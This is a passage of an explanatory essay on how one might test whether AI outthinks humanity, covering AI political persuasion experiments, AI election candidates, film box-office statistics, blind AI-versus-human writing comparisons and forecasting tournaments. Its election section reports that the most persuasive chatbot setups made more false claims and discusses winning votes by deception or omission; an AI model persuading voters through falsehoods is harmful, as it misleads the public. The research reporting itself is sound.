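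In the other study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran experiments around presidential elections in the United States and Poland, a federal election in Canada and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. In the US presidential experiment, which had more than 2,000 participants, about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris, as Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. Across the experiments, roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month.

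If everyone warmed slightly to Harris, ratings of the candidates could shift by 3.9 points without anyone changing their vote. The participants had also agreed to take part and, according to Nature Asia (2025), knew that the AI would try to persuade them. A campaign has to reach people who would rather do something else, while its opponents try to reach them too.

### From persuasion to votes

In field experiments, a campaign contacts some randomly chosen voters and not others, and researchers compare how the two groups intend to vote or say they voted. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 such experiments with nine of their own. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have zero effect on whom Americans vote for in general elections. Contact months before the vote sometimes worked, but the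 effect wore off by Election Day, according to a Mother Jones account of the research. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) found in 59 randomised experiments that political advertising had small effects regardless of the message or the audience.

Some British research does find that campaigning affects results, as Pack points out in *Does political campaigning make a difference to election results?* This research compares how much parties do and spend in different constituencies, which is weaker evidence than an experiment because parties may work hardest where they already expect to gain.

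Kalla and Broockman's own brief, *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading*, describes a more important exception. The campaign group Working America ran early experiments to find which voters it could persuade, then concentrated on them. In one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls, experience and intuition. An AI system could presumably run many more such experiments than a human team. The average effect of zero reflects the methods campaigns have usually used, and a much better strategist might use different ones.

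Suppose that a system did manage to add two percentage points to its candidate's share of the two-party vote. Those points come from the opponent, so the gap between them changes by four:

new margin = old margin + 2 × gain

A gain of two percentage points in vote share turns a 49 to 51 loss into a 51 to 49 win, but a candidate who would have lost 47 to 53 still loses, 49 to 51. The gain therefore changes the winner only in races that the candidate would have lost by less than four points. Suppose the system worked on 100 races, and its candidates would have lost 50 of them without its help, only five by less than four points. With its help, they would win 55 and lose 45.

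Colombia's presidential runoff in June 2026 was close enough that two more points would have made Iván Cepeda president. He lost by one percentage point, or nearly 251,000 votes, as Garcia Cano and Suárez (2026) report in *Progressive candidate concedes Colombian presidential election to Trump-backed outsider*. Two points would not have changed the 2024 result in the British constituency of Brighton Pavilion. UK Parliament's *Election for the constituency of Brighton Pavilion on 4 July 2024* gives the Green winner, Siân Berry, 28,809 votes and the Labour runner-up 14,519. To win, Labour would have had to win over 7,146 of Berry's voters, about a quarter of them.

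If one in 20 people who talked with the system switched to its candidate, it would have to talk with 40% of all voters to gain even two points. Computing power might not be the obstacle, but getting that many people to talk could be, since the conversations in the 2026 experiments typically lasted 14 minutes and the participants were paid. A lost election is therefore very weak evidence that a system is a poor persuader.

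### Why a run of wins is weak evidence

A consultancy's AI system might work on ten campaigns and win all ten. If each client already had a 95% chance of winning, all ten would win about 60% of the time without the system (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). If each race was an even contest, all ten would win less than one time in a thousand (0.5^10 ≈ 0.001). How strongly the record suggests that the system helped therefore depends on each client's chances without it, which partisanship, money and incumbency affect. These factors may also affect who hires the system, since well-funded campaigns can afford better tools.

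The 2026 American midterms show how election results can also understate AI's abilities. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) cites an estimate that campaigns and their backers spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. But comparing candidates who had these ads with candidates who didn't would largely mean comparing Republicans with Democrats, so anything else that hurt Republicans that year would look like an effect of the ads. People also ran these campaigns and used AI to make the ads, so the results don't show how well an AI could plan a campaign.

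A fairer test would use many comparable races and a coin toss in each to decide which candidate gets the system and which gets a human team with the same budget. The system would then work for the richer candidate, the incumbent or the locally dominant party about half the time, so these advantages would tend to cancel out.

Researchers should also compare vote shares with forecasts made before the coin toss, because counting wins ignores the margins. Suppose that results in such races vary around the forecast with a standard deviation of four points, and that the system gains two points over the human team. It would then win about 69% of the evenly matched races, which is hard to distinguish from luck in a handful of contests. Over 64 races, the standard error of its average gain would be 4/√64, or half a point, so a two-point gain would stand out clearly.

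The test would still need human opponents who work without AI, and they are getting harder to find. Birnbaum and Allison, in *Data centres to deepfakes*, describe a "mad dash" by American candidates and consultants to use AI for ads and targeting. A system that lost to such a campaign might have lost to another AI. Beating an average human team also wouldn't show much about whether the system could beat the best one, so the organisers would have to recruit the strongest strategists they could find and give them enough staff and money. Another objection is ethical, because the coin tosses could change who governs.

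### When AI stood for office

A few candidates have put the AI itself forward. Steve Endacott, a businessman, stood in Brighton Pavilion in 2024 as "AI Steve".

ITV News' *'AI Steve' stands as MP candidate for Brighton Pavilion* (2024) describes a plan in which voters could talk to the AI at any hour and help it create policies, while Endacott, a human, would attend Parliament. AI Steve came last of eight candidates with 179 votes, or 0.3%. The AI may not be the only reason for the result, because Endacott had also come last in a local election in 2022, as a Conservative, according to Who Can I Vote For?'s *AI Steve*.

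In Cheyenne, Wyoming, Victor Miller ran for mayor the same year on behalf of a chatbot called VIC (Virtual Integrated Citizen). He received 327 votes, about 3% of the total, according to Fox News' *Wyoming mayor's race sees AI candidate curveball*, which also reports that OpenAI had shut down his account. Wyoming Public Media's *Candidate behind 'AI for mayor' loses the primary* (2024) reports that the sitting mayor won the primary with more than 6,000 votes. VIC was never legally a candidate, and Laramie County's *Cheyenne mayoral candidate Victor Miller* states that only Miller was on the ballot.

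Miller tried again in 2026, for the US Senate. State officials rejected the application after he refused to confirm that the candidate was human, and a federal judge dismissed his challenge on 22 September, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Judge denies Wyoming AI candidate* (2026).

Colombian voters saw an AI's name on the ballot in March 2026, when Gaitana IA ran for seats reserved for Indigenous representatives, though the legal candidates were two people. Gaitana won fewer than 3,000 votes, under 2% of the total for the Indigenous seat, as The Bogotá Post's *‘Gaitana IA’* reports. It was meant to pool human opinions, not to outthink anyone. Its members would vote yes or no on each bill, and the majority would decide its position, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Gaitana, a Blue AI Bot, Enters Colombia’s Parliamentary Race*.

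*Synthetic political actors* (Malý, Sandri and Barberà, 2026) studies ten AI candidates and parties in eight countries. Some were meant to win office, but others were mainly symbolic or experimental, and most had little organisation behind them. The results therefore show at most that few voters chose an openly artificial candidate without a strong party, and don't measure how well AI can campaign. A serious test would probably put the AI in charge of a human candidate's campaign, which would also avoid the legal obstacles to an AI standing for office.

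### Better arguments or better lies

A system could win votes with better arguments or with lies, and the count would look the same. If it won by finding true and relevant points that its rivals had missed and explaining them clearly to voters, the win would be evidence of knowledge and judgement as well as persuasiveness. Winning by deception would show that the system could predict what people would believe, but it might have won only because it was willing to do things its rivals weren't. A human campaign that forged a scandal might have won too. A fair contest would have to hold both sides to the same rules.

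The experiments give some reason for concern about deception. In the 2025 Science study, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate.

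The false claims may have been a by-product, though. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, but this is weak evidence because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and how much participants felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

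Voters therefore can't be relied on to separate a win by argument from a win by deception. Someone else has to check the claims, so the test again depends on expert graders, with their limits. Checking each claim isn't enough either, because arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission", as David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 studies, points out in AIhub's report. A checker has to know what the system left out to notice an omission.

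Randomly assigning the system a side helps a little here. The merits of the case might explain its success if it gained votes only when it had the stronger case, but not if it gained just as many for either side of the same race. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that in the Nature study, chatting with an AI moved people in three countries toward whichever candidate they had liked less, which points toward the second possibility.

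## Producing blockbuster films

People who propose a hit film as proof of superintelligence could mean one that sells a huge number of tickets or one that critics and audiences think is very good. Ticket sales count millions of choices about what to watch, while ratings record what people thought afterwards, and the two often differ. Scott (2026), in *The Biggest Box Office Disappointment Of 2026*, calls *Wildwood*, by the studio Laika, the most acclaimed animated film of the year. The film earned only $12.2 million in its opening weekend in North America, on a reported budget of around $100 million.

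*Niu Lai*, a Chinese animation by a director and his mother, cost less than 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) and has crude modelling and a simple plot, according to City News Service's *China's First Fully AI-Made Cinema Feature Draws Sparse Audiences*, but it took 64.3 million yuan. Lang (2026) reports in *China's First AI Feature Flops At The Chinese Box Office* that it earned only about 7,700 yuan in its first ten days in August. Then clips of its stiff animation spread online, people went to see it together, and its takings grew more than 8,000-fold. A cinema owner would have judged the film a failure after ten days and a success after ten weeks.

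### The same songs in eight worlds

Each film opens only once, so nobody can see how it would have done if different people had seen it first. In the Music Lab experiment, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) avoided this problem by running the same market for songs several times. They built a website where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them from one to five stars and download the ones they liked. The 14,341 participants came mostly from a website for teenagers.

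The site randomly assigned some visitors to an independent group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. The site randomly split these visitors among eight "worlds", each showing only its own download counts, which started at zero. A song's share of downloads in the independent group measured its "quality", meaning its appeal to people who didn't know what others chose.

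In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than in the independent group. The worlds also disagreed about which songs were the hits. The researchers measured this by averaging the difference in each song's share of downloads between every pair of worlds. Two groups of independent listeners would also differ a little by chance, so the researchers repeatedly split the independent group in half and compared the halves. The worlds differed more than the halves did.

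The experiment had two versions. The first showed the songs in a grid in random order, and the second listed them from most to least downloaded, which made the crowd's choices harder to ignore. The inequality between songs and the differences between worlds were both larger in the second version.

The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", a song by 52metro that ranked 26th of 48 for quality. It came first in one world and 40th in another.

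The worlds had the same songs and similar listeners, so an expert could not have predicted in which world "Lockdown" would become a hit, however much they knew about either. Salganik and colleagues suspected this is why experts in the entertainment business predict hits so badly. They also expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, which have advertising, critics and conversations between friends. But films differ much more in budget and publicity than 48 unknown songs do, which may make some films' results easier to predict.

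### What a heavy tail does to an average

Box-office figures are consistent with this. *Uncertainty in the Movie Industry* (De Vany and Walls, 1999) covers 2,015 films released between 1984 and 1996. They earned an average of $17.0 million each in the United States and Canada, in constant dollars of the early 1980s, but the median was only $6.9 million. About 71% earned less than the average.

The reason is that a few films earn enormous amounts, which statisticians call a heavy tail. In an article on De Vany's work, Postrel contrasts film revenues with people's heights, which cluster around an average. The tallest person in a group of ten hardly changes the group's average height. But if nine films earn $7 million each and a tenth earns $200 million, the tenth raises the average from $7 million to $26.3 million, which is far from what any of them earned. A studio's average revenue therefore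 depends mainly on whether it happened to have a blockbuster.

Among films that earned at least $40 million, De Vany and Walls found that the share earning more than *x* million dollars was close to

share above x = (40/x)^1.91

By this formula, about 27% of the films that reach $40 million go on to reach $80 million, and about 27% of those reach $160 million. With heights, the fraction that reaches the next step up falls quickly at each step. When the exponent is below 2, the distribution has infinite variance, so the measured spread of revenues doesn't settle down as more films come out, because sooner or later a bigger hit increases it again. The usual margins of error assume that the spread settles down.

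De Vany and Walls concluded that revenue forecasts have "zero precision", which is probably too strong. An exponent of 1.91 is only just below 2, above which the variance is finite, and they found 2.26 for films without stars. Walls (2005) compared several curves and based his calculations on one with finite variance, although he went back to infinite variance in *General stable models of the rate of return to Hollywood films*. A few films dominate the total under any of these curves.

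Some features of a film help predict its revenue. The median film with a star earned $32.5 million, compared with $4.9 million for the median film without one. Films with stars also had larger budgets and opened in more cinemas, so the stars don't explain the whole difference. An AI system with a big studio's money, actors and distribution would have the same advantages, so its results would look good even if it added nothing.

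### How many films would be enough?

Only about 22% of the films in De Vany and Walls's data broke even or better in cinemas. A filmmaker of average ability therefore has about a one in five chance of passing a test that requires one profitable film.

Testing with ten films is better, but not by much. If each film has a 22% chance of success, independent of the others, the probability of at least five successes is about 4.8%. If 100 average filmmakers each released ten films, about five filmmakers would pass this test, and newspapers would write about those five. The test would also miss real talent, since a system that doubled the chance of success to 44% would pass only about 47% of the time.

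With 50 films, the organisers could set the pass mark at 17 successes. An average filmmaker would pass about 3.5% of the time, and a system twice as likely to succeed with each film would pass about 94% of the time. But to support the claim that it outthinks humanity, the system would have to beat the best studio. If the best studio succeeded with 40% of its films and the system with 50%, the organisers would need about 300 films from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each side made 20 films a year, that would take 15 years.

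A better design could reduce the number. The organisers could count films that earn more than a fixed multiple of their budget, so that one blockbuster doesn't decide the result. They could also give both sides the same budget, advertising and number of screens, and draw lots for the release dates. A streaming service could adapt the Music Lab design by showing each film to many separate groups of subscribers who can't see one another's choices, and averaging the results. But the test would then no longer measure the ability to start a craze like the one for *Niu Lai*, which is part of what makes a blockbuster.

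### Works beyond their audience's taste

Even if a system made enough films to rule out luck, audiences would reward only what they can enjoy. A film whose plot made sense only to viewers who could track what each of 40 characters believes about all the others would confuse almost everyone and flop. A less capable system that had noticed how much people like reunion scenes could easily make a more successful film. The test therefore measures how well a system satisfies human taste, and any ability beyond that would not raise its score and could even lower it.

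Time solves part of this problem. *Moby-Dick* sold poorly during Herman Melville's lifetime and became a classic decades after his death. But the readers who changed the verdict were human too, so waiting would not help a work that no human could ever appreciate. In medicine, a growing tumour can show that the doctors were wrong, but nothing comparable can show that a film was better than everybody thought, and some people would deny that the idea even makes sense.

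One reply is that pleasing an audience is the whole task, so a film can't be too good for its audience. A comedian whose jokes nobody laughs at has failed, however clever the jokes are. Studios have spent decades and a great deal of money trying to predict what people will pay to see, yet most of the films in De Vany and Walls's data lost money. A system that predicted this more reliably than any studio would have a superhuman skill.

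That seems right, but producing blockbusters would be about as narrow a skill as winning elections. There may also be a limit to how reliably anyone can do it. If a film's success depends partly on who happens to see it first and what they tell their friends, a system that understood the audience perfectly would still have flops. The system could do better if it also managed the publicity, but then the test would measure marketing along with filmmaking.

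### Blind comparisons of AI and human writing

Different readers prefer different things, so it is too simple to speak of "the audience". Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked graduates of leading American creative writing programmes and three AI models to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors. Readers then compared one human passage with one AI passage, without being told which was which, and chose the better one. The readers were 28 experts, who had the same training as the human writers, and 516 college-educated general readers.

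In one condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had only instructions and examples. In the other, which covered 30 of the authors, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT, training it further on the complete works of the author it had to imitate. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage, calculated from the published odds ratios (in brackets). An odds ratio above 1 favours the AI.

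| Readers and question | AI with instructions only | AI fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, writing quality | 27% (0.13) | 58% (1.87) |
| General readers, writing quality | 57% (1.82) | 70% (5.42) |
| Experts, closeness to the author's style | 29% (0.16) | 74% (8.16) |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 51% (1.06) | 80% (16.65) |

When given only instructions, the AI won on quality among general readers but lost badly among experts. A test using only one of these groups as judges would have given a clear result, but the opposite of the other group's. General readers also agreed with one another much less than experts did. On a scale from 0 (no more agreement than chance) to 1 (complete agreement), general readers scored 0.08 on quality and experts scored 0.41.

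After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI. But it was compared with trained writers imitating famous authors, not with those authors, and an imitation task can't reveal writing better than anything people have produced. Passages of 450 words also don't test plot or structure. Much stronger models have come out since, so the results for AI given only instructions probably understate what it can do now.

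Experts in other comparisons have been harsher. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) analyses four sets of stories by people and AI systems. In one, literary critics preferred the AI's text to the novelist Patricio Pron's 13.12% of the time, and in another, expert evaluators preferred the AI's text 2.16% of the time. These figures may depend on the human writers' skill as well as the AI's, so they can't be compared directly with those in the table.

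### What a label changes

Chakrabarty and colleagues hid who had written each passage because people tend to rate the same work lower when told that AI made it. An openly AI-made film might therefore fail because of its label. Sellers of fiction act as if the label hurts sales. In The Decoder's *Human writers face an impossible race against chatbots*, Elizabeth Ann West, whose company publishes AI-generated novels, says that they sell "just fine" if the publisher hides the AI. Coral Hart, who hides the use of AI, produced more than 200 romance novels in a year and earned at least $100,000. These are claims from two people with something to sell, not a controlled comparison.

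Hart's output also raises a problem for any test that counts hits. Suppose one novel in 100 becomes a bestseller by luck. An author who writes two a year has a 2% chance of a bestseller that year, but one who publishes 200 has an 87% chance. A fair test would have to give both sides the same number of attempts.

Doubts about a text's origin can end a book deal even when the text hasn't changed. Jerry Falade recently signed a deal worth more than $2 million for his debut crime novel after fourteen publishers bid for it. His agents then withdrew the book because they could no longer confirm that he had written it without AI, although their email, quoted in The Substack Post's *An author’s $2 million book deal was pulled over suspected AI use*, still called it "an incredible manuscript". Falade denies that AI wrote it and says that he used AI only for research, according to The Week's *When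 bots write books*. Publishers have a commercial reason to avoid AI-generated text, because it has no copyright protection, so the withdrawal doesn't prove that anyone liked the book less.

Secret use of AI also makes it hard to find a human baseline. A National Bureau of Economic Research study cited by The Week found AI-generated text in about half of the books published in 2025 and sold on Amazon. Philenews' *Το τεχνητό «χέρι» πάνω στο χειρόγραφο* reports that AI text made up more than a quarter of the book in about 20% of 14,419 self-published works of fiction. None of those books disclosed the use of AI. They had a smaller share of sales, but a growing number were reaching the top of the rankings. Software can't reliably separate the human books from the rest, since the detector that Chakrabarty and colleagues used caught 97% of the passages produced by ordinary prompting but only 3%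 of those from fine-tuned models.

### AI films in cinemas

No AI-made film had become a blockbuster by early December 2026. *Sanxingdui: Future Past*, which its producers call China's first fully AI-generated cinema feature, opened on 23 October. Lang reports that it cost more than 10 million yuan ($1.5 million), took nearly 100 people over two years to make and had earned 1.21 million yuan by the following Monday. *China's first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release flops* (Ganglani, 2026) also puts its takings at about $180,000. Cinemas scheduled more than 10,000 screenings on the opening day, so distribution wasn't the main obstacle, but about one person attended each, according to City News Service.

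Some viewers praised the pictures and music but complained about characters whose appearance changed, lips that didn't match the speech and a disjointed story. Apart from these faults, the film had no stars and opened in a quiet period, and a cinema publicist suggested that people used to watching AI animation for free wouldn't pay for a ticket. Investors had been more hopeful than audiences. Shares in the producer, Bona Film Group, rose by the exchange's daily limit on three of six trading days after it announced the release date.

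The film *Critterz*, which is being made partly with OpenAI's tools, missed its planned premiere at Cannes after OpenAI closed its video generator Sora. Landymore reports in *OpenAI’s Attempt at an AI-Generated Pixar-Style Movie Is in Shambles* that the producers now hope to release it in early 2027. One producer says that 15 people are making it in nine months, instead of 300 people in three years. If so, AI has made filmmaking cheaper, which would be valuable even if the films were no better.

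*Gods Don't Give Gifts*, the first fully AI-generated feature released in American cinemas, opened in Los Angeles on 4 December and goes wider in January. CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* reports that AI generated every image, but people supplied the voices and music, and about 31 people worked on the film. Its director, Zack London, has 1.6 million YouTube subscribers, according to TheWrap's *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following*. His team is copying the release strategy of another YouTube creator's film, *Iron Lung*, which made more than $50 million worldwide without AI as its selling point. The January results for London's film may depend on how many of his fans turn out and how many other people stay away because they know AI made it.

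## Beating forecasting crowds and financial markets

People can check forecasts against later events, which they can't do with an audience's judgment of a film. If a crowd puts the chance of a ceasefire by March at 60% and an AI system puts it at 70%, anyone can compare both numbers with what happened. Thousands of people already publish such forecasts or bet on them, so the collective baseline is on record. Forecasting is therefore the most direct way to compare an AI system with the collective intelligence of a large group.

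### How crowds and prices pool information

Metaculus combines its users' forecasts on yes-or-no questions by taking the median, with more weight on recent forecasts. Wild guesses hardly move a median, but taking the median also wastes information. Suppose five people start from even odds, and each independently learns something different that justifies an estimate of 70%. The median is 70%. Someone who had all five pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by 7/3 five times and get about 69 to 1, or 98.6%. A system could therefore beat this crowd using only what its members already knew.

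In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. When a contract costs 60 cents, a trader who believes the chance is 70% expects to gain 10 cents per contract. Buying pushes the price up until nobody expects enough profit to keep buying. Traders who are confident can bet more, and those who are often wrong lose money and therefore influence. Share prices pool information about companies in much the same way, but no event settles what a share was worth, so testers compare an investor's returns with the market's.

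The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a system "efficient" relative to people if no person can predictably improve on its estimates. An efficient system can still be wrong, as long as people can't tell in advance whether an estimate is too high or too low. If critics knew that its probabilities for ceasefires were usually too high, they could beat it by subtracting a few points. Finding one person who can do this reliably shows that the system isn't efficient. If testers find no one, the strength of the evidence for efficiency depends on how thoroughly they searched. Yudkowsky's model for the idea is the stock market, where most people can't tell whether a share is overpriced. A share price still isn't a superintelligence, because it estimates only what a share is worth.

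### How many questions a fair test needs

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, which Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, define as

(f − o)²

where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Say that the true probability of an event is 0.7 and the crowd's forecast is 0.6. The crowd scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, while a perfect forecaster who answers 0.7 scores 0.09 or 0.49. On average that gives

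crowd: 0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.22

perfect forecaster: 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

No forecaster, however intelligent, can expect to score below 0.21 on such a question. The crowd's forecast was off by ten percentage points, but correcting that error completely would lower the expected score by only 0.01.

Luck easily hides a gain that small. The perfect forecaster beats the crowd by 0.07 when the event happens and loses to it by 0.13 when it doesn't, so the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.092 per question. Over *n* independent questions, the average difference has a standard error of 0.092/√n, so the expected gain of 0.01 equals two standard errors when *n* is about 340. Even then, the perfect forecaster's measured gain would reach two standard errors only about half the time, because luck is as likely to shrink it as to enlarge it. The questions also have to be independent,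 and ten questions about the price of oil provide much less evidence than ten unrelated questions.

For a perfect forecaster, the general formula is

n = 16p(1 − p) / (p − f)²

where *p* is the true probability and *f* is the crowd's forecast. If the crowd is off by only five points, at 0.65, the number rises to about 1,340. Better human forecasters therefore make it harder to prove that anything is better than they are.

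If the system instead has evidence that the crowd lacks, and this raises its estimate to 0.95 while the crowd stays at 0.6, the formula gives about six questions. A superintelligence could beat the crowd more visibly when more of the crowd's uncertainty comes from ignorance rather than chance, because a better forecaster can remove only the ignorance.

### How much of the future anyone could predict

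The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think that chance accounts for most of the error in skilled human forecasts. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. If they are right, a superintelligence would roughly tie with a good human team, so a tie wouldn't be evidence that an AI falls short of superintelligence.

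Daniel Reeves makes a similar case from a study he co-wrote in 2010. In it, prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on films' box-office takings. The film model used little more than screen counts and Google search traffic. Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that leagues deliberately keep sport unpredictable, using salary caps and drafts to even out the teams. In the sports data, the markets' Brier score was only 0.04 better than answering 50% every time. On Metaculus, where most questions are geopolitical, professional forecasters beat that baseline by 0.13.

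That leaves the professionals with a score of about 0.12, and nobody knows how much further a better forecaster could lower it. Alexander thinks it about 70% likely that AI will go far beyond the best humans. A system that scored 0.06 would prove him right, but one that stalled near 0.12 might have reached either the limit of what is knowable or just the limit of its own ability.

### What the latest comparisons found

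The closest thing to a controlled match is a series of Metaculus tournaments between professional forecasters ("Pros") and bots. The bots are AI forecasting systems, typically language models with extra software that directs their research. Metaculus pools each team's forecasts and compares the two on the same questions. It hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots, and it picks the bot team's ten members by their results on questions the Pros didn't answer, so it can't select bots that just got lucky on the questions used for the comparison.

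*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score in each season. A score of zero means the bots and the Pros did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
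| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If the two teams were equally good, they would produce a gap at least as large as the latest one more than 90% of the time. That doesn't prove they are equal. In spring 2026 they shared 99 questions, and the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87, a modest lead for the Pros, to 2.37, a smaller lead for the bots. The worked example suggests that 99 questions are too few to detect a small difference.

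The best individual forecasters were still human, and four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Size alone didn't make a crowd strong. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far worse than the top ten bots.

An AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of entrants forecast things like the price of Brent crude and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Metaculus forecasters had given a 15% chance that a bot would win.

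A Cup has only about fifty questions, so the winner usually needs luck as well as skill. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, written in July, found that only two of the spring's top ten humans were also in the top ten partway through the summer. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, describes Cup placings as closer to exhibition results than to stringent head-to-head tests.

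Alexander also tried to compare bots and humans on Metaculus's forecasting scale. He extended the trend for ordinary language models to July 2026 and added nine months of progress to account for the specialised software, which put the best AI at around 31 and the top Pros at 36. People in the field told him that the nine-month figure was out of date and probably too low. He judged the best humans and bots too close to tell apart, with bots perhaps slightly ahead in finance and humans slightly ahead elsewhere. In a later Astral Codex Ten post, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, he wrote that AI forecasters equalled or beat top humans on traditional questions.

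ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. An earlier update on the benchmark, Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, gave superforecasters a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, a score of 0.101, where lower is better. It projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems had probably done so by July 2026. A test comparing the accuracy of the best system, from Cassi AI, with that of the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, which is no evidence that either was more accurate.

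The human forecasts in that comparison are old, however. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that 39 superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, and that only 57 of their questions about real-world events from prediction platforms have been resolved. The AI systems answered different questions later, and the benchmark statistically adjusts for difficulty to compare the scores. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teamwork is known to improve accuracy. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is a good one, since a test of collective intelligence should let the humans collaborate. The institute has planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

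### Beating the price

Half of the questions in each ForecastBench set come from prediction platforms, and forecasters can see a recent market price for each of them. A system can therefore give humanity's answer by copying the price. Dominus compared 527 entries with the market prices available to them and found that 442 did significantly worse. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

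The correction matters because, with so many entries, a few will beat the price by luck. Dominus estimates that about two would do so by luck alone, and two did: Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast. But other people had singled out both before Dominus did the analysis, so they can be tested on their own. Their p-values are then 0.004 and 0.017, fairly good evidence that each added information beyond what was in the price. The superforecasters scored 0.083 on their 57 questions, compared with 0.100 for the market.

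The market price also accounted for most of ordinary language models' advantage over a constant forecast of 50%. Dominus used an index on which that forecast scores 50 and higher is better. ForecastBench's baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, though copying the price would have scored about 71. These models are weaker than the specialised systems. Still, a system that needs the crowd's answer to do well hasn't surpassed the crowd. To test a claim about outthinking humanity, testers would need to withhold the price and then see whether the system could beat it.

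Other comparisons give similar results. The Financial Times tested an AI forecaster on past US Federal Reserve decisions, taking precautions to keep later information from it. According to Good Judgment, the AI matched the market, and its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) makes a similar claim about 25 rounds of ForecastBench, though it is a company's own preprint. In interim results from the 2026 men's football World Cup, reported in The Scientist's *AI and Humans Duel to Predict World Cup Outcomes*, AI agents did better than the human crowd but worse than the betting odds, so a claim that AI has "beaten the crowd" means little unless it specifies which crowd.

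### Turning $100,000 into $1 million

In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing an AI system's practical ability by giving it $100,000 and asking it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The system would have to find a product, deal with manufacturers, and market and sell the product. Some human entrepreneurs could pass this test, so passing it wouldn't show that a system had surpassed all of humanity.

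Public trials have been much more modest. In 2025 Anthropic let a version of its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because employees persuaded Claude to give discounts. Models have improved greatly since then, so the result is now mostly of historical interest.

The recent trials involve bets and investments, and most of the figures come from companies that sell AI forecasts. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch started with Suleyman's sum of $100,000 on the prediction market Kalshi and gained 6% between June and September 2026. The company also says it is beating the stock market. Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen, says he used AI to turn $35 into more than $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months.

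Risk taking alone can produce large gains. Suppose a system has no skill and makes only fair bets, so that its expected wealth stays at $100,000. It can't have more than a 10% chance of reaching $1 million, because otherwise its expected wealth would be higher than $100,000. But it can get the full 10% by staking everything on one bet at nine to one. If 100 developers tried this, about ten would pass Suleyman's test. The other 90 probably wouldn't publicize their losses, so the public would hear mainly from the winners, an example of survivorship bias.

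By the same reasoning, fair bets would turn $35 into $1.94 million at most once in about 55,000 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation for any one trader chosen in advance. But if a million people had gambled that aggressively, up to 18 of them could have done it by luck, and Summer's return is reportedly the sixth-best in Kalshi's history. Preseen's bot also came third in the spring Metaculus Cup, so skill probably played a part, though the return doesn't show how much.

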